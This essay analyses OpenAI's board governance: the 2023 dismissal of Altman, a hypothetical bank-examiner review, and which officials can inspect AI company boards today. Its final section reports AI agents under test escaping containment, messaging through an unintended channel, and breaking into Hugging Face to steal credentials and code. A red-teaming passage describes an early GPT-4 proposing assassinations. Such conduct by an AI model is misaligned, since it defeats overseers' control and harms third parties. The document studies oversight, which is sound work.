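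The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he heard about the idea on a call that weekend and didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about it and recalled that Toner was the most supportive. Toner testified that a merger was worth considering "among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026). Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. The talks can't have reassured employees who already suspected that the board wanted to break up the company.

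When executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed. Toner's position had more legal support than it may seem, because the directors owed their duties to the mission, not to the company's survival. Fortune (2023) reports that a lawyer had pressed her to resign at once, warning that she would otherwise breach those duties.

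The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff work for anybody else. On 21 November they agreed to bring him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board formed a special committee to look into the dismissal. In questioning Sutskever, Eddy identified its members as Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who had both joined the board as part of Altman's return. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. The committee hired WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

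In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. WilmerHale found that the directors who dismissed Altman had acted within their broad discretion, had not expected to destabilise the company, and had accurately described their reasons in their public statement. But it also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever also testified that the process was rushed.

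WilmerHale's best-known conclusion, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", means only that the directors were not obliged to dismiss him. WilmerHale had already accepted that they were entitled to. The summary contains no verdict on the individual allegations, such as those about the GPT-4 approvals or the Startup Fund.

WilmerHale also found that the dismissal arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This can be reconciled with Toner's testimony that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. The directors may have had no particular reason to think a product was dangerous, but no longer believed what Altman told them about how OpenAI had checked it. That distrust would have been serious enough by itself for directors who depended on him for this information.

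Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new independent directors. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and added board committees.

The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. According to the directors' published account, the firm briefed the special committee several times on its progress and conclusions, and the committee gave it the resources and authority for a comprehensive review. Without a written report, a later director or an outside official can't check OpenAI's summary against the findings, though the spoken briefings may well have told Taylor and Summers all they needed to know. Zilis testified that her biggest worry was that the public had never learned what the investigators found.

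## What would a supervisor have found at OpenAI before November 2023?

Suppose that supervisors with a bank examiner's powers start work at OpenAI in January 2022. They review the board once a year, follow the company between reviews, and occasionally sit in on a board meeting. They do not know that the directors will dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

### A rule against hindsight

The supervisors in this experiment can use only information that existed on the date in question. On 1 December 2022, they know that ChatGPT came out the day before, but not how popular it will become. They can ask OpenAI for any company document and interview anyone who works there. They can't search personal phones or recover messages that no longer exist.

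Each step also has to be one that examiners would have taken without hindsight, which is the hardest part of the rule to keep. Anyone who followed the trial knows to ask for the GPT-4 file of OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Examiners in 2022 would have asked for it only as part of some routine, such as comparing what managers tell the board with the underlying records.

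Suppose a year's board packs and minutes contain 40 statements that examiners could check in this way. If they picked ten at random, they would probably miss the safety review claim about GPT-4, which would have a one in four chance of being picked. If they instead checked every claim that a product had passed a safety review, they would be certain to test it. The experiment assumes they check every such claim, because safety approvals are about the closest thing an AI company has to a bank's risk limits.

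The rule leaves two biases in place. Lawyers and journalists picked out the warning signs below after the dismissal, whereas supervisors would have met them among hundreds of ordinary items. The experiment also assumes that OpenAI would have had supervisors at all. Nathan, an early tester of GPT-4, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the company had only a couple of hundred people in 2022. The Federal Reserve's guidance on boards applies only to institutions with at least $100 billion in assets. A system with a similar size threshold might well have left OpenAI out until ChatGPT made it famous.

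### Eight warning signs

OpenAI's minutes from this period are not public, so the column on packs and minutes assumes that the company kept reasonably full ones. An asterisk marks a sign that is based partly on a disputed or second-hand account.

| Warning sign | Visible in pack or minutes? | Visible to an observer? | Likely to come out in a director interview? | Only found by checking operating records? | Earliest date |
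| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice of ChatGPT's launch | Yes, by its absence from earlier packs | Yes, if directors complained at the next meeting | Yes | No | December 2022 |
| Claim that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 features* | The claim, but not that it was wrong | The claim only | Not until Helen Toner learned the truth | Yes | Winter 2022 |
| Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India* | No | No | Not until a director heard of it | Yes | Probably late 2022 or early 2023 |
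| Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund | No | No | No, because directors didn't know | Yes | First review, 2022 |
| Proposed Helion deal | Yes, with the conflict of interest | Yes | Yes | No | Before Shivon Zilis left the board in 2023 |
| Empty board seats | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mid-2023 |
| Executives' complaints about Altman* | No | No | Only in autumn 2023 | Partly, and also from interviews with staff | October 2022 |
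| Altman's account of legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo* | Perhaps, if he repeated it to the board | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Autumn 2023 |

The board's papers would have clearly shown only the problems with ChatGPT, Helion and the empty board seats. The evidence is firmest that the board wasn't told about ChatGPT, since two former directors described this under oath. Zilis said it was the first concern about Altman she raised inside the company, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Examiners could have confirmed it in an hour by checking whether the earlier board packs mentioned ChatGPT.

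Supervisors would then have asked what the directors did about it. If the entire board voiced "extreme concern", as Zilis testified, the next minutes should record an action, such as a rule that managers tell the board before any public release. The public evidence doesn't show whether the board adopted one. If it didn't, the supervisors would have criticised the directors too, for complaining without following up.

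It is harder to say how serious the lapse would have looked in December 2022. OpenAI could have replied that ChatGPT was a research preview. Nathan points out that it ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the GPT-4 he had been testing. He took this as a good sign because OpenAI was trying its safety controls on the weaker model first. Supervisors without hindsight would probably have made only an informal remark about notice.

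The Helion papers would have counted in Altman's favour. By Zilis's account, Altman and Greg Brockman disclosed their conflict of interest and did not vote, which is how a board should handle a conflict. Examiners would have checked whether the remaining directors got independent advice on the supplier. They would have learned of Zilis's bad feeling about the deal only if they had asked her.

Interviews with directors would not have revealed that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, because the directors did not know. But the fund dated from 2021 and its legal papers listed its owner, so supervisors could have found out in their first review. Examiners can ask for a list of every entity that carries a company's name, with its owners, without suspecting anything. This is the clearest case in which supervisors would have known something important before the directors did, and the evidence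 doesn't depend on anyone's memory. OpenAI accepts that Altman owned the fund and disputes only whether that mattered.

To find the India test, examiners would have needed to compare the DSB's approvals with a list of where people were using GPT-4. Microsoft had the best such list, and supervisors of OpenAI might have had no authority over Microsoft. They would have depended on someone at OpenAI knowing about the test and recording it.

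The hindsight rule makes the executives' complaints much weaker evidence. Examiners could have read Mira Murati's list of 30 September 2022 within days. Field reports that, by her account, OpenAI's main aim was $100 million in revenue and Altman did not mind how the company got there. She also asked him to bring his concerns about her to her directly, because she didn't want to hear them from others. But in the published extracts she does not accuse him of deceiving the board. In October 2022 the list would have read like the complaint of an overworked executive at a fast-growing company, which is how Murati described it under oath. Fortune (2025) notes later reports that several executives had questioned Altman's suitability for his job, so interviews with senior staff might have turned up more.

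Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Toner are not independent witnesses. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited all three when they attacked Altman's credibility in court. But Sutskever took most of his material from Murati, and both of them had spoken to Toner before she voted. Murati is also the main witness who spoke to both Altman and Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo. Supervisors could have asked Kwon what he had told Altman, and asked the DSB whether it had reviewed the model. Those answers would have settled a point that the trial left open, but they would have come very late, because OpenAI released the model in the same month that the board dismissed Altman.

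### What a director hadn't tried

Another warning sign would not have appeared in any board pack. In August 2022, OpenAI gave Nathan, who ran a company that used its models, early access to what became GPT-4. He then spent two months on the "red team", a group of about 30 outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. By his account, only about half of them were engaged, and OpenAI gave them little direction. The early model did whatever he asked. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, by name. A later version that OpenAI expected to refuse dangerous requests still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

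A member of OpenAI's red team told the company that he supported releasing GPT-4 but that the company did not have it under control. He asked whether it had set conditions for the release, and staff said they couldn't discuss it. He then contacted a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, although she was confident she could get access. OpenAI learned of the conversation from another tester and removed him from the red team. When she asked about him, staff told her he wasn't to be trusted, and she wrote back that she would take the matter up internally.

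This account comes from one tester, who wrote it days after the dismissal and had himself been removed from the project, and a company has fair grounds to remove a tester who discusses a secret product with outsiders. Still, examiners could have learned the main fact by asking each director whether they had used the model. They could also have requested the red team's reports and checked whether the board pack included them. If a tester's warning that the next model might be too dangerous to release had not reached the directors by the end of 2022, examiners would have had a better reason for concern than anything in the minutes. That finding would also have met the hindsight rule, since examiners routinely check how quickly staff pass bad news upwards.

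### The DSB approvals, step by step

Bank supervision methods fit the claim about the DSB approvals best. The following reconstruction assumes that the press account is right and that Altman made the claim at a board meeting in December 2022. The documents and the later dates are invented.

The minutes might read, "The chief executive reported that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4." Examiners reading them in January would have no reason to doubt this. But because they check all safety approvals, they would ask the Deployment Safety Board's staff, rather than the chief executive's office, what the team submitted for each feature and what the panel decided, when, and with what conditions. If Altman made the claim in a phone call or an email instead, the examiners would learn of it only if a director mentioned it or if they asked for the board's correspondence.

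The DSB sends one decision. For the other two features it has nothing, which could have happened in several ways.

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The panel agreed orally and nobody wrote it down | Panel members, interviewed separately, describe the same decision |
| The panel approved the features after the board meeting | A decision dated later than the minutes |
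| Another manager told Altman that all three had passed | A briefing note or message to that effect |
| Altman knew that the panel had approved only one | A message telling him so before the meeting |

Examiners would have to consider all four explanations, and only the last means that he deliberately misled the directors. They would also ask whether the two unapproved features had reached any users. If so, OpenAI had bypassed its own safety check. Otherwise, the only problem so far was that the directors believed something false.

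A supervisor's letter has no need to settle what Altman knew. It could say:

> Management told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but the panel has a record of approving only one. The directors had no copy of the decisions and no independent way to check the statement. The company should correct the statement at the next board meeting. After that, it should give directors the written decision for every approval that management reports, and let the head of the panel speak to the independent directors without the chief executive present.

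The directors might have wanted more than this, but examiners could support every sentence with documents. The first remedy also makes a repeat much harder. If it had been in place in November 2023, Altman could not have relied on a conversation with the legal department about GPT-4 Turbo, because the directors would have expected either a decision from the panel or a written explanation of why there was none.

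The DSB may have kept poor records. Toner was still worried about its "fragility" when she gave her deposition, Local News Matters reports. If its records were poor, the examiners would have found no decisions for any of the three features and could not have shown that the claim was false. They could still have reported the missing records, because a board can't rely on a safety panel that can't produce its decisions.

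Speed is a bigger problem. If the examiners had sent their entry letter on 16 January 2023 and taken as long as the Federal Reserve's manual allows, their findings would have reached the board on 6 May, after GPT-4 came out in March. OpenAI would have sent its plan by 20 June and heard back by 20 July. An expedited examination might have finished in time, but it is not clear that a discrepancy in a small company's paperwork would have justified one. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 principles, the examiners might not have issued a formal finding, since they would have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm. In that case they would have made an observation, which OpenAI could have ignored.

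Toner learned about the approvals without a supervisor's help. Examiners would have improved on this mainly by getting the documents from the people who made the decision and by writing to the whole board about the discrepancy, so that more than one director knew of it.

### What would have stayed hidden

Much of the evidence that persuaded the directors in autumn 2023 was in private messages, such as the texts between Altman and Brockman that Murati passed to Sutskever. Supervisors can require a company to hand over its own records, but that power may not cover messages on personal phones, and examiners would not have known that these messages existed.

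Supervisors who asked for the board's papers in October 2023 would also not have received Sutskever's disappearing memo. He testified that he had shown it to nobody at OpenAI except the three directors and probably Murati. Supervisors could have learned about it only if one of the directors had told them, and the directors had good reason to keep quiet while they were still deciding.

Examiners might also have missed the complaints themselves, though this is less certain. In one section of his memo, Sutskever alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for criticising Altman. Executives who believed this would have been careful about what they told anyone who might repeat it to Altman. The tester's removal from the red team would have given them another reason to be careful.

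However, some of OpenAI's executives might have spoken more freely to a supervisor than to the directors. Supervisors' interviews are confidential, Altman could not have fired the supervisors, and they can speak to every senior manager on the same schedule, so that no name stands out. At Royal Bank of Scotland, colleagues told the head of internal audit what they would not say in front of the chief executive. But Murati's reluctance to back the directors after the dismissal suggests limits to what she would have put her name to.

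Even with an incomplete story, examiners would have had an advantage over the directors because they routinely interview people who attended the meetings in question. Sutskever testified that he had never discussed with the other directors whether to interview the people his memo suggested. Diane Yoon, who had attended Murati's meetings with Altman, could have confirmed or contradicted the claim of retaliation.

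### What a supervisor would have criticised in the directors

Supervisors rate a board as well as the managers it oversees, and they would not have rated OpenAI's directors well. Under the hindsight rule, examiners in 2022 could not have faulted the directors for mishandling a dismissal that came later, but they could have seen that the directors were unprepared for one.

In a first review, a supervisor would have asked for the board's plan to replace the chief executive. The events of November 2023 suggest that the board had no workable one. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and replaced her within three days. According to Toner's testimony in Field, Murati had told the board that she did not want the job unless it could "legitimize" its decision, but Toner thought that only Murati could do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she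 didn't realize that she was the wind." If the directors had discussed succession a year earlier, they would have learned whether their preferred candidate would take over without the chief executive's approval.

The board also had no evident procedure for a complaint against Altman. When the allegations came, the directors relied on Sutskever's largely unchecked memo. It repeated Murati's claim that Stripe, Brockman's previous employer, had essentially fired him. Sutskever had not asked Brockman about it, explaining that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. Supervisors who found no procedure in 2022 would have asked the board to write one that specified who would investigate and which outside lawyers would help.

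The law firm Foley & Lardner lists other things the directors seem to have failed to consider. Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, heard about the dismissal minutes before the public did. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal derailed it. The board announced its decision on a quiet Friday with no plan for further communication, so Altman's supporters filled the silence. Foley & Lardner could not tell whether the directors had taken outside advice beforehand, and thought any such advice must have been cursory. These judgements were made in hindsight, before OpenAI had published anything about its own review. However, examiners in early 2023 could have asked the simpler question of what the company would do if Microsoft withdrew its support, which required no foresight about Altman.

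Large American banks must answer questions of this kind in "living wills", plans for closing the bank in an orderly way if it fails. OpenAI's directors had an unusual need for such a plan because their duty was to a mission rather than to the company's survival. In November 2023 they had to work out over a weekend whether destroying OpenAI could serve the mission and whether to merge it with Anthropic. Foley & Lardner doubts that the law lets directors put humanity's interests ahead of those of the company's investors and employees to that extent. Whichever view is right, a board that might act on the principle should have taken legal advice first, and examiners could have asked to see it.

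Zilis's conflict of interest would have been another difficulty. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022 that Elon Musk was the father of her children, when a news outlet was about to report it. Local News Matters reports that the board decided she could stay. She testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk while she was a director. Euro area supervisors assess a director's conflicts of interest before the appointment, but OpenAI's board had to make its decision two years after it. Supervisors would have asked for the minutes of that decision and any safeguards attached to it. They would also have had to record that a director had kept something important from the board, which complicates any account in which only the managers lacked candor.

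### Would it have changed the outcome?

If the letter about the DSB approvals had arrived in May 2023, the directors would have had six months to act on it and an official document that did not rely on Murati's screenshots. They might have dismissed Altman earlier and with better grounds, or kept him under stricter rules. He might also have changed how he dealt with the board. But the letter might also have changed little. Silicon Valley Bank failed ten months after its supervisors told it that its board was ineffective.

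An earlier letter would also have done little to solve the directors' worst problem, that they could not or would not explain themselves. Under bank supervision rules, the letter would have been confidential, so the directors could not have shown it to the staff. American bank regulators publish their formal orders, but a mismatch in approval records would not have led to one.

No single item in the table would have justified dismissing a chief executive, either. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour led to the firing, not any one action. Examiners who dealt with the eight signs as they came up might have closed each one separately, and seen the pattern only if someone had the job of reading the files together.

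Supervisors could also have pressed OpenAI to fill the empty seats. Bank supervisors rarely choose directors, but they can require a board to recruit by a certain date, and in the euro area they can reject unsuitable candidates. With three more members, the board would have had nine, so the four directors who dismissed Altman would have needed a fifth vote for a majority. If each newcomer had an independent one in five chance of agreeing with them, the chance of getting at least one vote would have been 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. But the newcomers would have seen the same evidence and probably all accepted or rejected it together, which would have lowered that chance.

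If supervisors had got the empty board seats filled by the summer, Sutskever might have said nothing and the matter might never have come to a vote, because he had waited for the directors' departures before he acted. Sound advice could therefore have kept in office a chief executive whom four of the six directors wanted to remove. More experienced directors might equally have investigated the claims, prepared a successor and persuaded Altman to leave. Altman texted Murati during the crisis that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps", but he was writing to an ally in the middle of a negotiation, so the text is weak evidence that he would have gone.

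The strongest reason to expect no effect is that the staff and Microsoft held the real power, which is the main lesson Foley & Lardner draws. More than 90 per cent of employees threatened to leave. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, executives at one meeting gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise quit. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that his company was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control.

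Better evidence might have persuaded some employees, whose letter complained about the process. But the people who already had the evidence did not stay persuaded. Murati texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons", but she kept working for his return. Sutskever, who had written the memo, signed the letter demanding that Altman come back. Murati feared that the company would fall apart, and that danger came from the hundreds of people who were about to leave without having seen the evidence. If they had learned in May of a documented false statement, with no deadline and no rival job offer, fewer might have signed in November, though the testimony cannot settle this.

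A supervisor's licensing powers might have mattered more than anything in the board papers. Bankers who quit together can't open a new bank the following week, because they need a licence first. If developing frontier models had required a similar licence, Microsoft could still have hired OpenAI's staff, but it might have had to wait for permission before they could continue the same work. The staff's threat to leave would have been weaker, and the directors would have had more time to explain themselves.

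## Who can inspect an AI company's board today?

No public official has the standing access to an AI company's board that bank supervisors have to a bank's. Several officials could obtain board papers, but mostly by formal demand after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general comes closest to being a supervisor, and his authority covers OpenAI's board only because a charity controls the company.

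### The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation held 26 per cent of the company at the time, but its control comes from a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors.

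The two boards are nearly identical. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that appeared a year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. When the Foundation reviews the company's actions, the nine shared directors, who include Sam Altman, may be reviewing decisions they helped to make.

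The SSC belongs to the Foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that it had four members, so it now has five with Christiano if nobody has left. The SSC can require changes to a model or stop its release, even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

The SSC doesn't normally make the release decision, though. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) pointed out a weakness in this arrangement as it stood then. The board depended on the advisory group and a risk-testing team, Preparedness, to learn what the risks were, but the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. He therefore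 chose some of the people whose warnings the directors needed in order to check him.

OpenAI has since broken up the Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives two arguments for the change, that a central team's warnings can end up filed and not acted on, and that biology and cybersecurity risks are better assessed next to the engineers who build the systems. Those engineers also have releases to ship, so an examiner would want to know whose assessments now reach the SSC.

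The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's own testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had held up others by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and acknowledges that it is encouraging. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. An examiner would count a delayed release as strong evidence of challenge, but the public doesn't know which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or what managers changed in the meantime.

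Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under its prospectus, the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public investors cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

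Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier also hadn't seen any explicit rule that managers must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. If they don't have to, Anthropic's minutes might contain nothing about the company's most important decisions. Similarly, one of the Israeli boards learned of a new strategic partner only after the chief executive had picked it.

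Other developers have written down less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 per cent overall and 20 per cent for risk governance. A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its peers would have scored 75 per cent, so the low scores are not due to unattainable criteria. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Bank examiners use risk officers and internal audit to find out what managers left out of the board's papers.

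These scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do, and the documents can be out of date. OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025 and, according to Not For Private Gain, does not mention the SSC's power to stop a release.

### What the attorneys general secured

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charities that operate or hold assets in the state. His office investigated OpenAI's restructuring plans for a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, ran its own review. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

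Both offices let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) overlap on most points:

- The SSC stays a committee of the Foundation and keeps its power to stop a release.
- The SSC's chair is not a director of the company but may attend every meeting of its board and committees. He receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security.
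- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- At least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, must stay off the company's board from October 2026.

Kolter told Fortune that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. They place an observer in the company's board meetings, somewhat as the European Central Bank occasionally does at banks. But Kolter attends for the Foundation, and the California agreement does not require him to tell the state what he saw.

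Bonta's office gets less access than Kolter does. Senior company staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The agreement doesn't mention meetings with members of the SSC, the committee a supervisor would most want to interview. The office receives a copy of the contract that gives the SSC a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. The agreement doesn't entitle the office to minutes, board packs or a seat at a meeting.

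The office has its strongest information rights over corporate transactions. For example, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. During that period, Bonta can demand information relevant to the review and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He has no similar right before OpenAI releases a new model.

The mission-only condition is very hard to enforce because the attorneys general have no routine right to read the company's board minutes or board papers. Suppose managers ask the board to approve a safety measure that would delay a profitable release by two months, and the directors reject it. They would break the condition if they did so to protect revenue, but not if they thought the measure wouldn't work. The decision looks the same from outside either way, though the minutes and the board paper might show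 the directors' reason.

The agreement leaves Bonta's older powers intact. It cites section 12588 of California's Government Code, which lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. He can order people to produce papers and answer questions under oath without first accusing anyone of a breach. Since the SSC is a committee of the charity, its minutes and meeting packs are the charity's own records. On paper, his access is close to a bank supervisor's.

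In practice this is a power to investigate, because California has no team inside OpenAI that reads every board pack. Someone has to suspect that a paper is worth requesting. If Bonta found weak oversight, he could press OpenAI informally, but his formal remedy would be a lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers would also have a reason to resist handing over minutes voluntarily, because the 2006 privilege exception for banks doesn't cover AI companies and any legal advice in the minutes could lose its protection.

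Both attorneys general have promised to keep monitoring OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quoted Jennings in 2025 as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". As of September 2026, the coalition had found no public information on how often the meetings with OpenAI took place or what they covered.

### AI laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can require companies to hand over the technical documents the Act makes them keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide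 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether this reaches board minutes depends on the Act's code of practice, a voluntary text that companies can sign to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories promise to make a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and to give it adequate resources. An official checking that promise would naturally ask for the committee's minutes, and the power to demand "any additional information" needed to assess compliance probably covers them, though the company could argue that the minutes weren't necessary. The Act's articles on these models don't mention interviewing directors or attending meetings. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, does let officials inspect premises and interview people who consent.

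California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and send that office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. They must also run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who work on safety, and share the reports and the company's responses with directors at least once a quarter. A bank examiner would read board papers like these early in any review, but no California official has a routine right to see them.

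The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer document largely concerns released models and omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. A breach of the Preparedness Framework would therefore be harder to punish than a breach of the newer, weaker document.

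New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but has a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It places a new AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose staff already examine banks and insurers and know how to read a risk committee's papers. However, the Act relies on reports that companies file and does not give the office the department's power to examine firms.

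### Securities law and the courts

Investor protection law now applies to Anthropic in full. A listed American company must describe its board's role in overseeing risk, state how many times the board met, and name any director who attended fewer than three-quarters of the meetings. If a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, the company must disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director wrote about it.

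The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, can subpoena minutes and question directors, but only in a formal investigation. It would be checking whether investors were misled, not whether directors challenged management enough. Anthropic's outside auditors will also read the minutes every year as part of auditing its accounts.

OpenAI is a private company, but it reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. *OpenAI Report Card* says that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to look into Altman's business interests before the listing.

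Lawsuits give outsiders the most access to a company's internal documents, but they come later than other forms of review. *Musk v. Altman* revealed executives' personal stakes in OpenAI's suppliers, in addition to the testimony about Altman's dismissal. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, signed about two months after the California agreement, when Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The board's minutes should show who left the room for that decision, but a litigant can only get documents relevant to the claim, and Musk's claim concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Shareholders of Delaware companies can also inspect some board records if they show a proper purpose.

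The table sets out how far each power goes.

| Power | In force in December 2026? | Minutes and packs | Directors | When officials or litigants can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's agreement with OpenAI | Yes | No | Meetings with some Foundation directors twice a year | Routinely |
| California charity law | Yes | Yes, for the Foundation | Questions under oath | When the attorney general opens an investigation |
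| EU AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 for enforcement | Probably, on request | No express power | When the Commission needs to check compliance |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | No | No | When a company files or publishes reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No, due in January 2027 | No | No | When a company files or publishes reports |
| Securities law | Yes, fully for listed companies | By subpoena | By subpoena | When the SEC opens a formal investigation |
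| Court discovery | Yes | Yes, if relevant to the claim | Sworn depositions | When somebody sues |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI tested these arrangements in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's own reports, about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI didn't know it had provided. Around 700 of them then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

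Bank examiners usually check how long bad news took to reach the board, and that check fits this case well. The dates in the table are public, but there is no public record of what the SSC knew on each of them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the SSC's papers could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Agents begin using an improvised message board | Whether the SSC heard about it after an OpenAI team noticed that month |
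| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a test but advise that stopping it "was not required" | Whether anyone above those staff reviewed the advice |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | Whether managers reported the crash as a safety matter |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | Whether the SSC approved this, or knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public | When the SSC first learned of it |
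| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Whether the SSC saw drafts and asked for more |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | Whether the SSC set conditions |

Kolter testified about the two delays on the day the agents began using the message board, so his evidence covers none of this. OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the SSC's role except that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation. If managers told the SSC about the message board in June, it is overseeing an inquiry into advice it accepted. If they didn't, the inquiry should examine why they failed to inform a committee with the power to halt a release. The packs for May, June and July would show whether the SSC was told.

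The SSC might also lack the people to do the job. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The company must provide whatever staff the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, but the contract isn't public. OpenAI could have lent the committee analysts without announcing it, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that the committee is short of staff.

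OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders examine its internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, and the research group Redwood Research wrote their own report on how the agents behaved. This was closer to an inspection than anything the laws above have yet produced, but it was voluntary and brief, and it covered the agents rather than the directors. Anthropic and Meta models have also got into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers those cases less serious.

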